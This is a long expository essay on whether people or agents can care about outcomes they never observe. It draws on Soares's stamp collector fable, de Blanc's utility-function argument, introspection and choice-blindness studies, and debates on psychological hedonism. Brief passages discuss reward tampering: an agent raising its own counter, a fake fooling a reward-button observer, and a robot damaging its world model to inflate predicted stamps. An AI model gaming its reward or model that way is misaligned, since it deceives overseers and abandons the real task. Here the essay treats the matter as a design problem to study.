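# Internal and External Goals: Whether a Person Can Care About Outcomes They Cannot Fully Observe

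## The stamp collector story and the question it raises

Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether a person can want anything beyond their own mental states, such as pleasure or the belief that things are going well. The question arises in ordinary life whenever someone cares about an outcome they will never learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a parent who wants their young children to be prosperous as adults, long after the parent has died, and who takes steps that slightly raise the chances of this. The parent cannot know whether the steps will work. The parent appears to want the children's prosperity, but on another reading the parent wants the comfort of having provided for them, and would want nothing more if that comfort could come without the provision.

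People often pay for results they will not see. LIMRA's *2026 Facts About Life Insurance* (2026), a fact sheet from an insurance industry research body, reports that 52% of American adults say they have some life insurance. Asked why, 39% mention passing on wealth or leaving an inheritance, and 57% mention burial and other final expenses. The ownership figure comes from an online survey of 5,237 household financial decision-makers, conducted in January 2026, according to LIMRA's *Member PR Toolkit* (2026). These figures don't show which of the two readings of the parent is right, because a policy also gives the buyer peace of mind on the day of signing.

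### Agents, models and goals

Stating the question precisely requires a few terms. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, an animal or a robot. An observation is what reaches the agent through its senses. The state is how the world actually is at a given time, including the parts the agent cannot observe. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI, describes the usual picture, in which the agent receives sense data from the world and sends out actions that change it. Observations cover only a little of the state, so the agent has to fill in the rest with a world model, its internal representation of how things are and what its actions would lead to. Someone who hears rain on the roof and picks up an umbrella is acting on a world model, because they have not yet seen the wet street.

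Whether an internal goal is met depends on the agent's own mental states or sensory inputs, while an external goal depends on facts outside them, whether or not the agent ever learns those facts. Arbital illustrates the difference with an apricot on a plate. A good plastic imitation satisfies the goal of seeing what looks like an apricot there, but not the goal that there be an apricot on the plate, even if nobody ever bites into it. In Arbital's version, the agent is a machine with a camera, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot, so a fake that fools the observer also produces the reward signal.

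External goals need not be altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who considers James Joyce's *Ulysses* one of the supreme achievements of the human mind and wants every generation to have readers who love and understand it. This goal concerns the world outside the student's mind, but it is not altruistic, because the student is devoted to the book rather than to anyone's welfare. A person who wants to be famous after death also has an external goal, and a rather self-regarding one. The claim that people care only about their own mental states is therefore not quite the same as psychological egoism, the doctrine that self-interest ultimately motivates all human action, although an argument for one often serves as an argument for the other.

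Ordinary speech also blurs the difference between fulfilling a desire and satisfying the person who has it. A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, whereas a person is satisfied when they feel or believe that it has happened. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a desire is fulfilled without satisfying the person who has it. Parfit meets a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and comes to want very much for the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. Parfit used the case to object to a theory of well-being on which every fulfilled desire makes a person's life go better, since the recovery seems to do nothing for him. His objection works only if the recovery did fulfil his desire.

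The last term is the utility function, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number saying how much the agent prefers it. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, describes how an agent would use one. The agent works out the futures that a plan might lead to, gives each future its number, and averages the numbers, weighting each by how probable that future is:

expected utility of a plan = sum over futures of (probability of the future, given the plan) × (utility of the future)

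It then takes the plan with the highest average. The procedure doesn't specify what the numbers should depend on. De Blanc's two examples are pleasure minus pain and the number of living humans. Only the first depends entirely on the signals a mind receives, so de Blanc calls it perception-determined.

The parent's choice can depend on the utility function. Suppose the parent can put some savings in a trust, which raises the chance that the child will prosper from 0.5 to 0.7, or spend the money on a holiday. If the function gives 1 to every future in which the child prospers and 0 to the others, the trust scores 0.7 and the holiday 0.5, so the parent sets up the trust. If the function is instead the parent's own pleasure minus pain, what happens to the child after the parent dies doesn't affect the total, because the parent won't feel anything. The parent then takes the holiday, unless setting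 up the trust gives the parent more comfort than the holiday would give enjoyment. Much of the dispute over human motives is about whether this kind of comfort explains why people make such choices. Someone who sees only that the parent chose the trust cannot tell which function the parent used.

### The robot and its counter

*The Stamp Collector*, a fable by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2015), tells of some naïve philosophers who come across a robot that gathers trinkets. Given a choice, the robot always takes the option that leads to the most stamps in its inventory. It takes other trinkets, such as dice and bottle caps, only when it predicts that it can trade them for stamps within the next turn or two. The philosophers call it the stamp collector.

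Then the philosophers discover computers and work out that the robot is a program running on a processor inside its head. The program is too complicated for them to follow, but they establish that it models the world using only a few sensors, on its eyes and inside its inventory. One of them worries that if the robot acts only on a model in its head, it has no access to its real inventory and so cannot be trying to fill it. A colleague agrees that they misnamed the machine, and reasons that since the inventory is outside the robot's head, the robot must be maximising something inside its head, an internal stamp counter. Satisfied, the philosophers stop wondering how the robot works.

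Then somebody finds the counter. The experimenter cannot read its value but can raise it, so they offer the robot a choice between one stamp and no stamps with ten added to the counter. The philosophers expect the robot to choose the ten, but it takes the stamp.

The philosophers keep their theory by reasoning that refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter must itself have a "stampyness" worth more than ten stamps. When the experimenter asks what stampyness is, they explain that it is the robot's internal measure of how much an action would increase its stamp counter. The experimenter objects that the robot seems to be just collecting stamps. The philosophers answer that this is impossible, because the number of stamps is a fact about the outside world and the robot can only go by values in its head.

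The experimenter then raises the offer. The robot can either take one stamp or have Ackermann(g64, g64) added to its counter. The Ackermann function grows so fast that inputs of 4 and 2 give a number with 19,729 digits, and g64 is Graham's number, which has more digits than anyone could ever write down. The robot takes the stamp. The philosophers conclude that the stampyness of refusing must grow with the size of the offer, and that the robot must now be very happy to have had such a large offer to refuse.

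In the last trial, the experimenter offers the robot a choice between one stamp and having its counter set to the maximum. The robot immediately takes the stamp. Since no offer could raise the counter any higher, the philosophers decide that there must be a different counter, one that records "micro-stampyness", the amount the robot gains at the instant it selects an action, before anyone has had time to interfere. Soares thinks that the philosophers' reasoning has several flaws and that the robot takes whichever action it predicts will bring it more stamps.

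### The donor and the mother

In a second, much shorter story, the philosophers observe humans. For the first few weeks, everything they see fits the idea that humans pursue pleasure. The humans eat good food, have sex, and earn money to spend on pleasant things later. Then one human gives a large sum to charity. The philosophers are puzzled for a few minutes, until they conclude that giving the money away must have brought the human more pleasure than spending it would have.

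A mother then jumps in front of a car to save her child, which stuns the philosophers. One of them decides that the immediate micro-pleasure of choosing that action must have outweighed something, but Soares breaks off the sentence before the philosopher says what. The same idea appears in the robot's last trial, where a gain at the moment of choice replaced the counter as the explanation because the counter could no longer account for the robot's behaviour. For the mother, the moment of choice is nearly the only time she could feel pleasure from the action, since she may not survive it.

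Soares then leaves the fable and tells the reader directly that a person can care about the outer world and steer it too, "If you want to." This is a response to people who will say that humans only ever do what brings them pleasure, that altruism doesn't exist, and that people can care only about what is inside their own heads because they are trapped there.

### What the story was for

Soares published the story on 26 April 2015 on a personal blog, Minding Our Way, as part of a series about guilt. Soares had posted the introduction to the series on the forum LessWrong under the username So8res. That introduction, *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015), observes that many people are motivated mainly by guilt or shame. Some binge on television, then feel bad and work frantically the next day. Others work to exhaustion because they feel guilty when they stop. The habit seemed especially common among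 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The series aimed to help such people replace guilt entirely with intrinsic motivation.

The series starts with what Soares calls listless guilt, a vague unease that there ought to be something more to life. Someone may feel it after a whole day of video games, or try to drown it with drugs or parties. In Soares's experience, this guilt goes with a group of beliefs: that nobody can matter, that nothing is truly better than anything else, that humans only ever do what they want, that altruism does not exist, and that morality is a pleasant lie. Readers who hold these beliefs have no use for advice about pursuing worthwhile ends, because they think there are none. The stamp collector story was meant to weaken these beliefs first. Soares followed it with more thought experiments, including an offer to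 shoot the reader's dog and hide the fact perfectly, and urged readers to find something in the world they wanted to change. Soares hoped to turn a vague guilt about doing nothing into a sharper guilt about not doing one particular thing, which Soares thought more painful but easier to replace.

The audiobook of the series, *Replacing Guilt* (Truda and Soares, 2021), opens with a part titled "Fighting for something". The LessWrong page that collects the posts, also called *Replacing Guilt*, includes a similar passage, which says that what actually happens will matter in the end, not how anyone acted. So Soares was writing for readers who suspected that they cared about something beyond themselves but had talked themselves out of it. A reminder might be enough for them, but a reader who sincerely believes that all motives are internal deserves a fuller answer.

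### Three separate questions

The fable conflates several questions that need different kinds of answers. One is whether external goals are possible at all. The philosophers in the story infer that the robot cares about its counter from the fact that it works through sensors and a model, rather than from evidence about this particular robot's motives. The same inference would apply to every possible agent, including people. If the inference is sound, no experiment on human motives could find an external goal. A single coherent design for an agent with such a goal would be enough to refute it.

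Whether people actually have external goals is a separate question, largely for psychology. Soares could stipulate what the robot would choose, but nobody can do that for the donor or the mother. It might be possible to build a machine with the external goal of collecting stamps even if human beings, as evolution and upbringing have made them, want only to feel good. Evidence has to come from how people behave when they can have either the outcome or the feeling but not both, and from what they say they would choose in that situation. One clear human case would also show that external goals are possible.

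A further question is what makes a goal about one thing and not another. Everyone in the story talks as if a goal outside the robot's head would obviously be about stamps. But a robot that wanted only a certain reading from its inventory sensor would also have taken the stamp in all three trials, since changing the counter does not affect the sensor. The trials also don't show how the robot would respond to a perfect forgery. Something about the robot, its history or its surroundings must determine whether its goal concerns stamps, things that look like stamps, or signals from a sensor. The same difficulty arises for the parent, who will never observe the child's adult life and may be quite mistaken about the world in which the child will live it, yet whose wish is supposed to be about that life.

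## The argument that people can care only about what is in their heads

The philosophers in the stamp collector story drew their conclusion from how the robot worked, not from evidence about its motives. Six years before Soares wrote the story, Peter de Blanc had set out a similar argument about people in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, in order to refute it. It has three steps:

1. The state of a person's mind screens off the state of the outside world from the person's decisions.
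2. The input to the person's utility function is therefore a state of mind, and not a state of the world.
3. So when the person chooses between outcomes, they can compare only the experiences they anticipate, never the external consequences.

A defender of the argument will explain a willingness to die for others much as the philosophers explained the mother's leap, by saying that the person must expect a satisfaction just before death that outweighs the years they are giving up. De Blanc finds this psychologically unrealistic, and suspects that brains register joy and pain with something like tally marks, which would prevent them from registering very large amounts. De Blanc had no good reference for that suspicion, and it concerns only human brains. The argument's three steps, if they worked, would apply to any agent that makes decisions with a mind, so they need a more general answer.

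### Screening off

The term "screening off" comes from probability theory. One fact screens off a second from a third when anyone who already knows the first would learn nothing more about the third by finding out the second. Here the claim is:

P(decision | mind, world) = P(decision | mind)

Suppose someone hears rain and picks up an umbrella. If the sound had come from a neighbour's recording of a storm, it would have put them in the same state of mind, and they would still have picked up the umbrella. An observer who knew everything in their mind could predict what they would do without checking whether it was raining.

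The claim that the mind screens off the world from a person's decisions is close to true, as long as "mind" covers everything in the brain that affects the decision, including processes the person is unaware of. But it is true only of decisions. Whether the person stays dry depends on the weather as well as on their state of mind, so the mind does not screen off the world from the outcome. Whether they get what they wanted therefore depends on the world if they wanted to stay dry, but on their mind if they wanted only to feel prepared. The person picks up the umbrella in either case, so screening off is compatible with both goals.

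The second step depends on an ambiguity in the word "input". A calculation has to operate on something the person has in mind, such as a mental picture of a wet street, so in that sense the input is mental. It doesn't follow that the result measures something mental. Someone adding up a household budget works with figures on paper, but the total is an amount of money.

The argument also shifts in time between its second and third steps. Screening off concerns the person's mind at the moment of decision, whereas anticipated experiences belong to the person's mind later on. De Blanc illustrates this with diagrams of someone comparing plans. A big box represents the person's present mind. It contains pictures of possible futures, each with a tiny box for the person's mind in that future. Everything the calculation uses is inside the big box, but it doesn't have to come from a tiny one. According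 to de Blanc, the argument's basic error is to confuse the big box with the tiny ones.

### Scoring two imagined futures

Suppose a retired engineer notices a crack in a bridge while passing through a town they will never visit or hear about again. Reporting it would mean a tedious afternoon on the telephone. The engineer imagines one future for each choice. In the first, they report the crack and the town repairs the bridge. In the second, they spend the afternoon in a café, and ten years later the bridge fails and injures twenty people. The engineer never learns what happened to the bridge in either future. The imagined futures have these features:

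| Feature of the imagined future | Report the crack | Go to the café |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's own pleasure minus pain | −2 | 3 |
| People injured on the bridge | 0 | 20 |

If the engineer's utility function is their own pleasure minus pain, the café scores 3 and reporting scores −2. If it is minus the number of people injured, reporting scores 0 and the café scores −20. The engineer can do both calculations from the same two mental pictures. The second requires no better access to the bridge than the first, because both use only what the engineer predicts.

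A defender of the argument may object that the table leaves out guilt. If the engineer expected to feel bad enough about the crack for the rest of their life, the first row would favour reporting too. Many engineers may well expect this, but including guilt only changes a number in the first row, and the engineer can still decide using the second.

Decision theory does not rule out the second row either. De Blanc notes that preferences based on any property of the imagined futures can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which someone's choices between gambles fit a utility function. One of these conditions is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The axioms constrain how preferences fit together but not what A, B and C are, so an outcome can be a feeling, a number of living people or, in de Blanc's example, how many people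 have ice cream cones.

One commenter on de Blanc's post offered a milder defence. Perhaps people say they would die for others because they enjoy thinking of themselves as that sort of person. If they did sacrifice themselves, it would be because losing that self-image seemed worse at that moment than dying. This version does not require a huge burst of joy before death, but it no longer follows from the fact that people decide with their minds. It is a guess about what motivates people, and it could be true of some and false of others.

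### Stove's worst argument in the world

The same pattern of reasoning appears in arguments about knowledge. In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world (Franklin 2002, *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*). Half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. Stove awarded himself the prize for the argument that people can know things only through their own forms of perception and thought, and therefore cannot know things as they are in themselves.

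Stove parodied it by arguing that people can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so they cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Franklin also quotes a shorter caricature by Alan Olding: "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." Both parodies present what a person needs in order to do something as an obstacle to doing it. De Blanc's three steps fit this pattern. People can weigh outcomes only by representing them in their minds, so, supposedly, they cannot weigh the outcomes themselves.

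Franklin illustrates the flaw in this argument with an electronic calculator. When someone types in 2 + 2, the wiring causes the display to show 4, and one could trace every step of this without mentioning arithmetic. Yet a full explanation also has to mention that 2 + 2 is 4, because the manufacturer arranged the wiring to follow the laws of arithmetic. Similarly, a neuroscientist might someday trace the engineer's decision to report the crack through brain states alone. That would not show that the decision had nothing to do with the bridge, since those brain states may have produced it because they represented the bridge as dangerous.

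Franklin thinks some doubts about knowledge remain even after the bad argument is exposed. Perceptual experience depends on what is inside the head, so there is a real problem about how people get from that experience to knowledge of the world. One answer is that an external world best explains their experience, but Franklin calls it embarrassing that philosophers do not know how such inferences work. The argument Stove attacked is bad because it goes straight from this problem to the claim that nobody can solve it.

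An engineer needs good evidence to know that a bridge is safe, but to want it to be safe, they only need to be able to think about it. So even if a sceptic proved that nobody can know anything about the outside world, people might still be able to hope for things there. To rule that out, the sceptic would also have to show that people cannot even think about the outside world.

### No one inside the robot

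Soares replies that the robot's program has no more "true access" to the hardware that stores the counter than it has to the stamps. The philosophers in the story assumed that the robot can reach the counter in its head but not the stamps in its inventory. Soares calls this the homunculus error, after the imaginary little person inside the head who looks over the mind's contents. Such a person would be close to the counter and far from the stamps, but there is only a program running on hardware.

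To maximise its counter, a robot would need a model that included the piece of its own memory holding the counter. It would have to predict what number that memory would hold after each available action, then choose the action with the highest prediction. A robot that wants stamps does the same with its inventory. Both robots act on predictions that can be wrong. A fault in the circuit that reads the memory would mislead the first robot, just as a fault in the inventory sensor would mislead the second. If a robot could not aim at stamps because it works from a model, then it could not aim at its counter either, and it could have no goals.

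People may differ from the robot, because a person seems to have something better than a sensor reading of their own pain. Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, describe the ordinary view that I can tell, as nobody else can, that I am having certain thoughts, that an apple looks a certain way to me, or that my finger hurts. Philosophers call this privileged access. Some go further and say that people are acquainted with their experiences, meaning that they are aware of them directly, without inference. An apple can look red when it is not, but it is hard to see how a finger could seem to hurt without hurting. If so, people do have an inner region that they can know in a way they cannot know the outside world, and the comparison with the robot fails.

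One answer needs no evidence about introspection. People make choices about the future, and nobody has direct access to a pain they haven't yet had. Someone who puts off going to the dentist is comparing a predicted pain next week with a predicted pain next month, and may be wrong about both. If people could care only about what they had direct access to, they could not care about their own future pleasure, and the third step of the argument would be self-defeating. A defender can reply that the person will at least experience the pleasure directly when it comes, whereas the engineer will never experience the repaired bridge. This is a real difference, but it concerns whether the person will find out, and the defender still has to explain why people can want only what they will find out about.

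### What people know about their own minds

The other answer is that privileged access covers less than people suppose. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of experiments in which people explained their own behaviour.

In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named products that came to mind. Learning pairs such as "ocean–moon" raised the average rate of target answers, such as the detergent Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs,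 but they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mother used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint.

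Several experiments in the review concern motives directly. Valins and Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played them what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up for slides that warned of an electric shock but not for slides of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats. Yet when they were asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no change. Their motivation seems to have changed in some way that they could not report.

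Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices mostly by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file. Women read the file, rated the applicant, and said how much each of several facts, such as the applicant's looks or a spilled cup of coffee, had influenced them. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence a rating. For ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows what should count, the correlation with the true effects was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did no better or worse.

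Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. More importantly, Nisbett and Wilson did not deny privileged access. They accepted that people know their current sensations and what they are attending to, and know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. On their account, people lack access to the process that leads from these to a choice. A recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stockings study does not support even this conclusion, because the shoppers were asked what caused their decision, and failing to identify the causes is not a failure to introspect the deciding itself.

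Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Each person saw fifteen pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports were included. Many praised a feature that only the rejected face had, which could not have been their original reason. They sounded as confident explaining the switched photographs as they did explaining their real choices. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the effect choice blindness and presented it as a way to continue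 Nisbett and Wilson's work.

Later experiments found very different detection rates. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, they detected 107 of 264 altered ratings (about 41%). In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people who had picked someone out in an identification task noticed 19% of the swaps immediately and 61% at some point.

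The gap between noticing immediately and noticing at some point may mean that some people see the swap and keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found otherwise in a computer version of the experiment. Its 41 participants chose between colour photographs, with eight swaps each, and spoke up in 56% of the swapped trials. After learning about the trick, they looked through all the pairs and picked out the ones they thought had been swapped. They identified 92% of the swaps either during the trials or in this later review. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Of the ten people who never spoke up, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up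 reasons for choosing them.

This weakens the case for choice blindness, but it doesn't show that everyone in the 2005 experiment was pretending. That experiment used skilled sleight of hand, which gives people more reason to doubt their memory than a computer does, and its three swaps gave them fewer chances to become suspicious than eight would. Still, Grassi and colleagues found that only 10 of their 41 participants reported the first swap when it happened, while 31 picked it out later, so failing to report a swap in these experiments is poor evidence that a person didn't notice it.

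There is also direct evidence that people can know how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the film's plot. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the true weights from the choices themselves. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists, asked to predict the result for homes, had guessed 0.44 on average. The research also made the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Other people who saw all of someone's choices, and earned money for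 accuracy, described that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

Morris and colleagues told their participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, and displayed the attributes on the screen. People are probably much worse at spotting influences they would never think to look for, such as the position of a stocking on a table. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel went further than Nisbett and Wilson, arguing in *The Unreliability of Naïve Introspection* (2008) that people make serious mistakes even about the experience they are having now. Even the more moderate view, that people know their feelings fairly well and the causes of their choices unevenly, has consequences for the donor and the mother in Soares's second story.

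The donor may be in an excellent position to know that they feel a warm glow while writing the cheque. But if they say they gave because of the glow, they could be as wrong as a shopper who says they chose a stocking for its knit. A donor who sincerely says they gave for the sake of the children could be wrong in the same way. Introspection can reveal a pleasure that accompanies an action without revealing whether the person acted for it. Even the accurate reports in Morris's studies show only that someone gave a lot of weight to the kitchen, not whether they wanted a good kitchen or the enjoyment of cooking in one.

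The robot's position differs somewhat from a person's, because people probably know their present pains better than they know anything outside them. But people can still care about things they know less well. For example, a person knows the state of their own kitchen far better than that of their neighbour's, and can still want the neighbour's kitchen not to catch fire.

### Explaining choice by another choice

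Soares also objects to how the philosophers explain the robot's behaviour. They wonder how it can choose outcomes with more stamps, and answer that it chooses outcomes with a higher counter. This replaces one choice with another without explaining how the robot can choose at all. Soares compares it to explaining why a wall is red by saying that it consists of tiny red atoms, or why living flesh moves by saying that it contains a life force. If choosing stamps is mysterious, so is choosing a high counter, and adding a second counter to measure the first would only postpone the problem.

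A proper explanation describes a mechanism whose parts do not choose anything. In Soares's version, the robot's program uses sensor data to build a model, including an estimate of how many stamps are in the inventory. It predicts the number of stamps that would follow each available action and outputs the action with the highest predicted number. Soares agrees that somebody could build a robot whose program does the same for a counter in its memory instead of the stamps. The hypothesis that the robot works this way is also a real explanation, though a slightly more complicated one, because the program has to predict what happens in the world and then what happens to the counter. The experimenter tested this hypothesis by offering to change the counter.

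The complaint is fair to the philosophers in the story, who define "stampyness" so that the robot always has more of it after whatever it chooses, but less fair to someone who thinks that people pursue pleasure. People can report pleasure, and they sometimes choose things that they know will give them none, so it is not just another name for choosing. A theory that ties choices to pleasure can therefore be wrong, which makes it a real theory. One reader of Soares's post made the related point that the idea of a life force was of some use as a placeholder, because it located the difference between living and dead flesh in the flesh itself. The mistake, in this reader's view, was to treat it as a complete answer.

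The extra complexity also counts for little in the human case, because human brains plainly contain systems that respond to reward, whereas it would be odd to assume that a stamp-collecting robot has a counter without evidence of one. Another commenter, under de Blanc's post, thought that most animals work by predicting their own future pleasure and pain, as their drug-taking suggests, and that the first reasonably intelligent machines would too because they are easier to build that way. Whether this view is right depends on what the brain's reward systems do.

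### Near causes and actual goals

Even without a little person in the head, the inside of the head might still be special because it is close. A robot's decision can change its own memory in very few steps, but adding a stamp to its inventory may involve motors, shopkeepers and the post, any of which can fail. Similarly, someone who wants to feel better about a distant famine can often do so in a minute by thinking about something else, whereas reducing the famine takes years and may fail. Closeness also matters for how goals arise, because a brain that learns from experience can learn only from signals that reach it.

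These are good reasons to expect that internal goals will be easier to satisfy, and perhaps easier to acquire, than external ones, but they don't show that external goals are impossible. A gardener controls the watering can much more directly than the tomatoes, but it would be strange to conclude that the gardener cares only about watering. Causal closeness is also a matter of degree, and it doesn't change sharply at the skull. A toothache next year is causally further from a person's present decision than the light switch beside them. Anyone who argues from closeness has to explain how close an outcome must be for a person to care about it, and why a limit on what people can easily control should limit what they can want.

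A stronger objection concerns how much this proves, even if it is all true. Soares writes that a robot will tend to accumulate stamps if its model is correlated with the world and it takes the actions that it predicts will bring in more stamps. His claim depends heavily on those conditions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the story thought Soares was right about psychology, but said that for AI the story passed over the work, not yet done by anyone, of designing algorithms that keep an agent's world model matched to the world where its goals are concerned. Soares's mechanism picks the action with the most *predicted* stamps. If the robot could get a higher prediction by damaging its model than by finding stamps, something in its design would have to make it prefer the stamps, and saying that it wants stamps does not explain how to build that in.

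De Blanc set out only to refute the argument that every utility function must be limited to what the agent observes, as one reader pointed out, and a single exception is enough for that. Several other readers complained that the post had refuted nothing, since a utility function that counts only the paperclips in an agent's field of vision is coherent. It is, but that does not show that every utility function must be like it. De Blanc ends by telling readers that decision theory allows them to care about family, friends and humanity, though it equally allows them to care only about their own pleasure. A wholly selfish engineer who goes to the café makes no mistake in decision theory, and neither does one who stays on the telephone all afternoon for the sake of strangers. Which of them real people resemble is a question about human motives, and the fact that people think with their brains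 does not answer it.

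## Whether people always act for their own satisfaction

Psychological hedonism is narrower than psychological egoism. Egoists hold that people ultimately seek only their own good, and hedonists add that the only good people ultimately seek is pleasure and freedom from pain. A thoroughly selfish person can still have external goals, such as wealth or posthumous fame. An egoist can accept that people want these things for their own sake, but a hedonist has to say that people want them only for how they will feel. Hedonism therefore conflicts more directly with the view that people care about outcomes they will never observe.

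Both doctrines concern ultimate desires, which are not means to anything further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go there. The desire to go there is instrumental, because the person has it only as a means to the coffee. Hedonists can accept that Soares's donor wants to help people and that the mother wants her child to live. They hold that these desires are also instrumental. La Rochefoucauld, whom the psychologist Daniel Batson quotes in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), thought that even the most disinterested love was a kind of bargain from which self-love expects to profit.

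Egoism could be false even if nobody were altruistic. The English clergyman Joseph Butler pointed out in 1726 that a vengeful person can want somebody else to suffer, which is a desire for neither person's good. The student's wish for *Ulysses* to have devoted readers is another desire of this kind. If anyone wants even one such thing for its own sake, both egoism and hedonism are false.

### Butler on food and stones

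Butler's best-known argument against hedonism, in *Fifteen Sermons*, starts from the fact that people enjoy eating food but would not enjoy swallowing a stone. He attributed the difference to their appetite for food. The pleasure comes from getting something they already wanted, so they must want something besides pleasure. By the same reasoning, the mother could not feel relief at her child's escape unless she had wanted the child to escape.

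In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson object that Butler left out the question of why people want the food. That desire could itself come from a desire for pleasure:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler's argument covers only the last three items in this chain, but hedonism is a claim about the first. A diner who books a restaurant table purely for the enjoyment wants the meal before enjoying it, as Butler described, but is still acting as a hedonist would expect. Also, not every pleasure needs an earlier desire, since a passer-by can enjoy the smell of a bakery without having wanted to smell anything.

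A defender of Butler can reply that the chain explains wanting a meal better than it explains wanting a child to be safe. If the mother wanted her child's safety only as a means to relief, why would that safety relieve her? Her relief seems to depend on her already caring about the child. A hedonist may answer that a brain can produce feelings without any prior concern. People who notice that running lifts their mood may take it up for that reason, even if they didn't care about running before. If evolution or upbringing has tied strong feelings to a child's safety, a parent could likewise notice the link and protect the child for the sake of those feelings.

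So Butler did not refute hedonism, because the dispute depends on where a parent's feelings come from, which is a question of fact. His argument does defeat the inference that because the mother felt relief, relief was her aim. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, trace that inference to a confusion between two forms of hedonism. In the strong form, pleasure is always the goal of action. In the weak form, reaching any goal always brings pleasure. The weak form could be true of a person who cared only about other people's welfare.

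### When "want" covers everything

Another argument for hedonism is that people only ever do what they want, but "want" has two senses. In the broad sense, it refers to whatever moves a person to act, so the donor wanted to give and the mother wanted to jump simply because they did so on purpose. In the narrow sense, it refers to what a person would enjoy, as when someone doesn't want to go to the dentist but goes anyway. The broad claim doesn't support hedonism, because it is true even of a saint who never thinks about pleasure. The narrow claim is about human psychology, and anyone who makes it has to explain why people go to the dentist, perhaps by pointing to the toothache that the visit prevents.

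In the post that follows the stamp collector story, Soares argues that if "want" describes everything people do, it distinguishes nothing, and speakers will need new words to separate what they do for enjoyment, such as stargazing, from what they do for people they care about, such as giving to charity. This is slightly too strong. "Mortal" describes every human being and still tells us something, because we can say what an immortal one would be like. The broad sense of "want" is uninformative because no deliberate action could fail to fit it, and micro-stampyness has the same defect.

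One commenter under the story described a choice that tests the narrow claim. The commenter still gave to charity after losing their Christian faith. After much introspection, they were fairly sure they would be happier giving half as much and spending the rest on visiting close friends in Guatemala, but they did not want to. If hedonism is true, someone with those beliefs should book the trip. A hedonist can suggest that the commenter overlooked some guilt, and people do often misjudge the causes of their own choices, but the hedonist then needs evidence of the guilt. Saying that the commenter must have wanted to give the full amount does not support hedonism.

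### Testing what people are after

Batson and Shaw use an office romance to explain how an observer can find out someone's ultimate goal. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who is well off. Frank wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. At lunchtime she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Her attention that morning fitted either goal because she still needed Frank to get to the concert. To test why people help, a researcher has to separate the possible goals in the same way, by letting people get the personal benefit without helping or help without getting the benefit.

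Batson and his colleagues ran many such experiments on empathy, by which they meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. People who feel more empathy tend to help more. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that this is because empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare. The most obvious hedonist alternative is that people find it unpleasant to watch someone suffer, and help in order to end that feeling.

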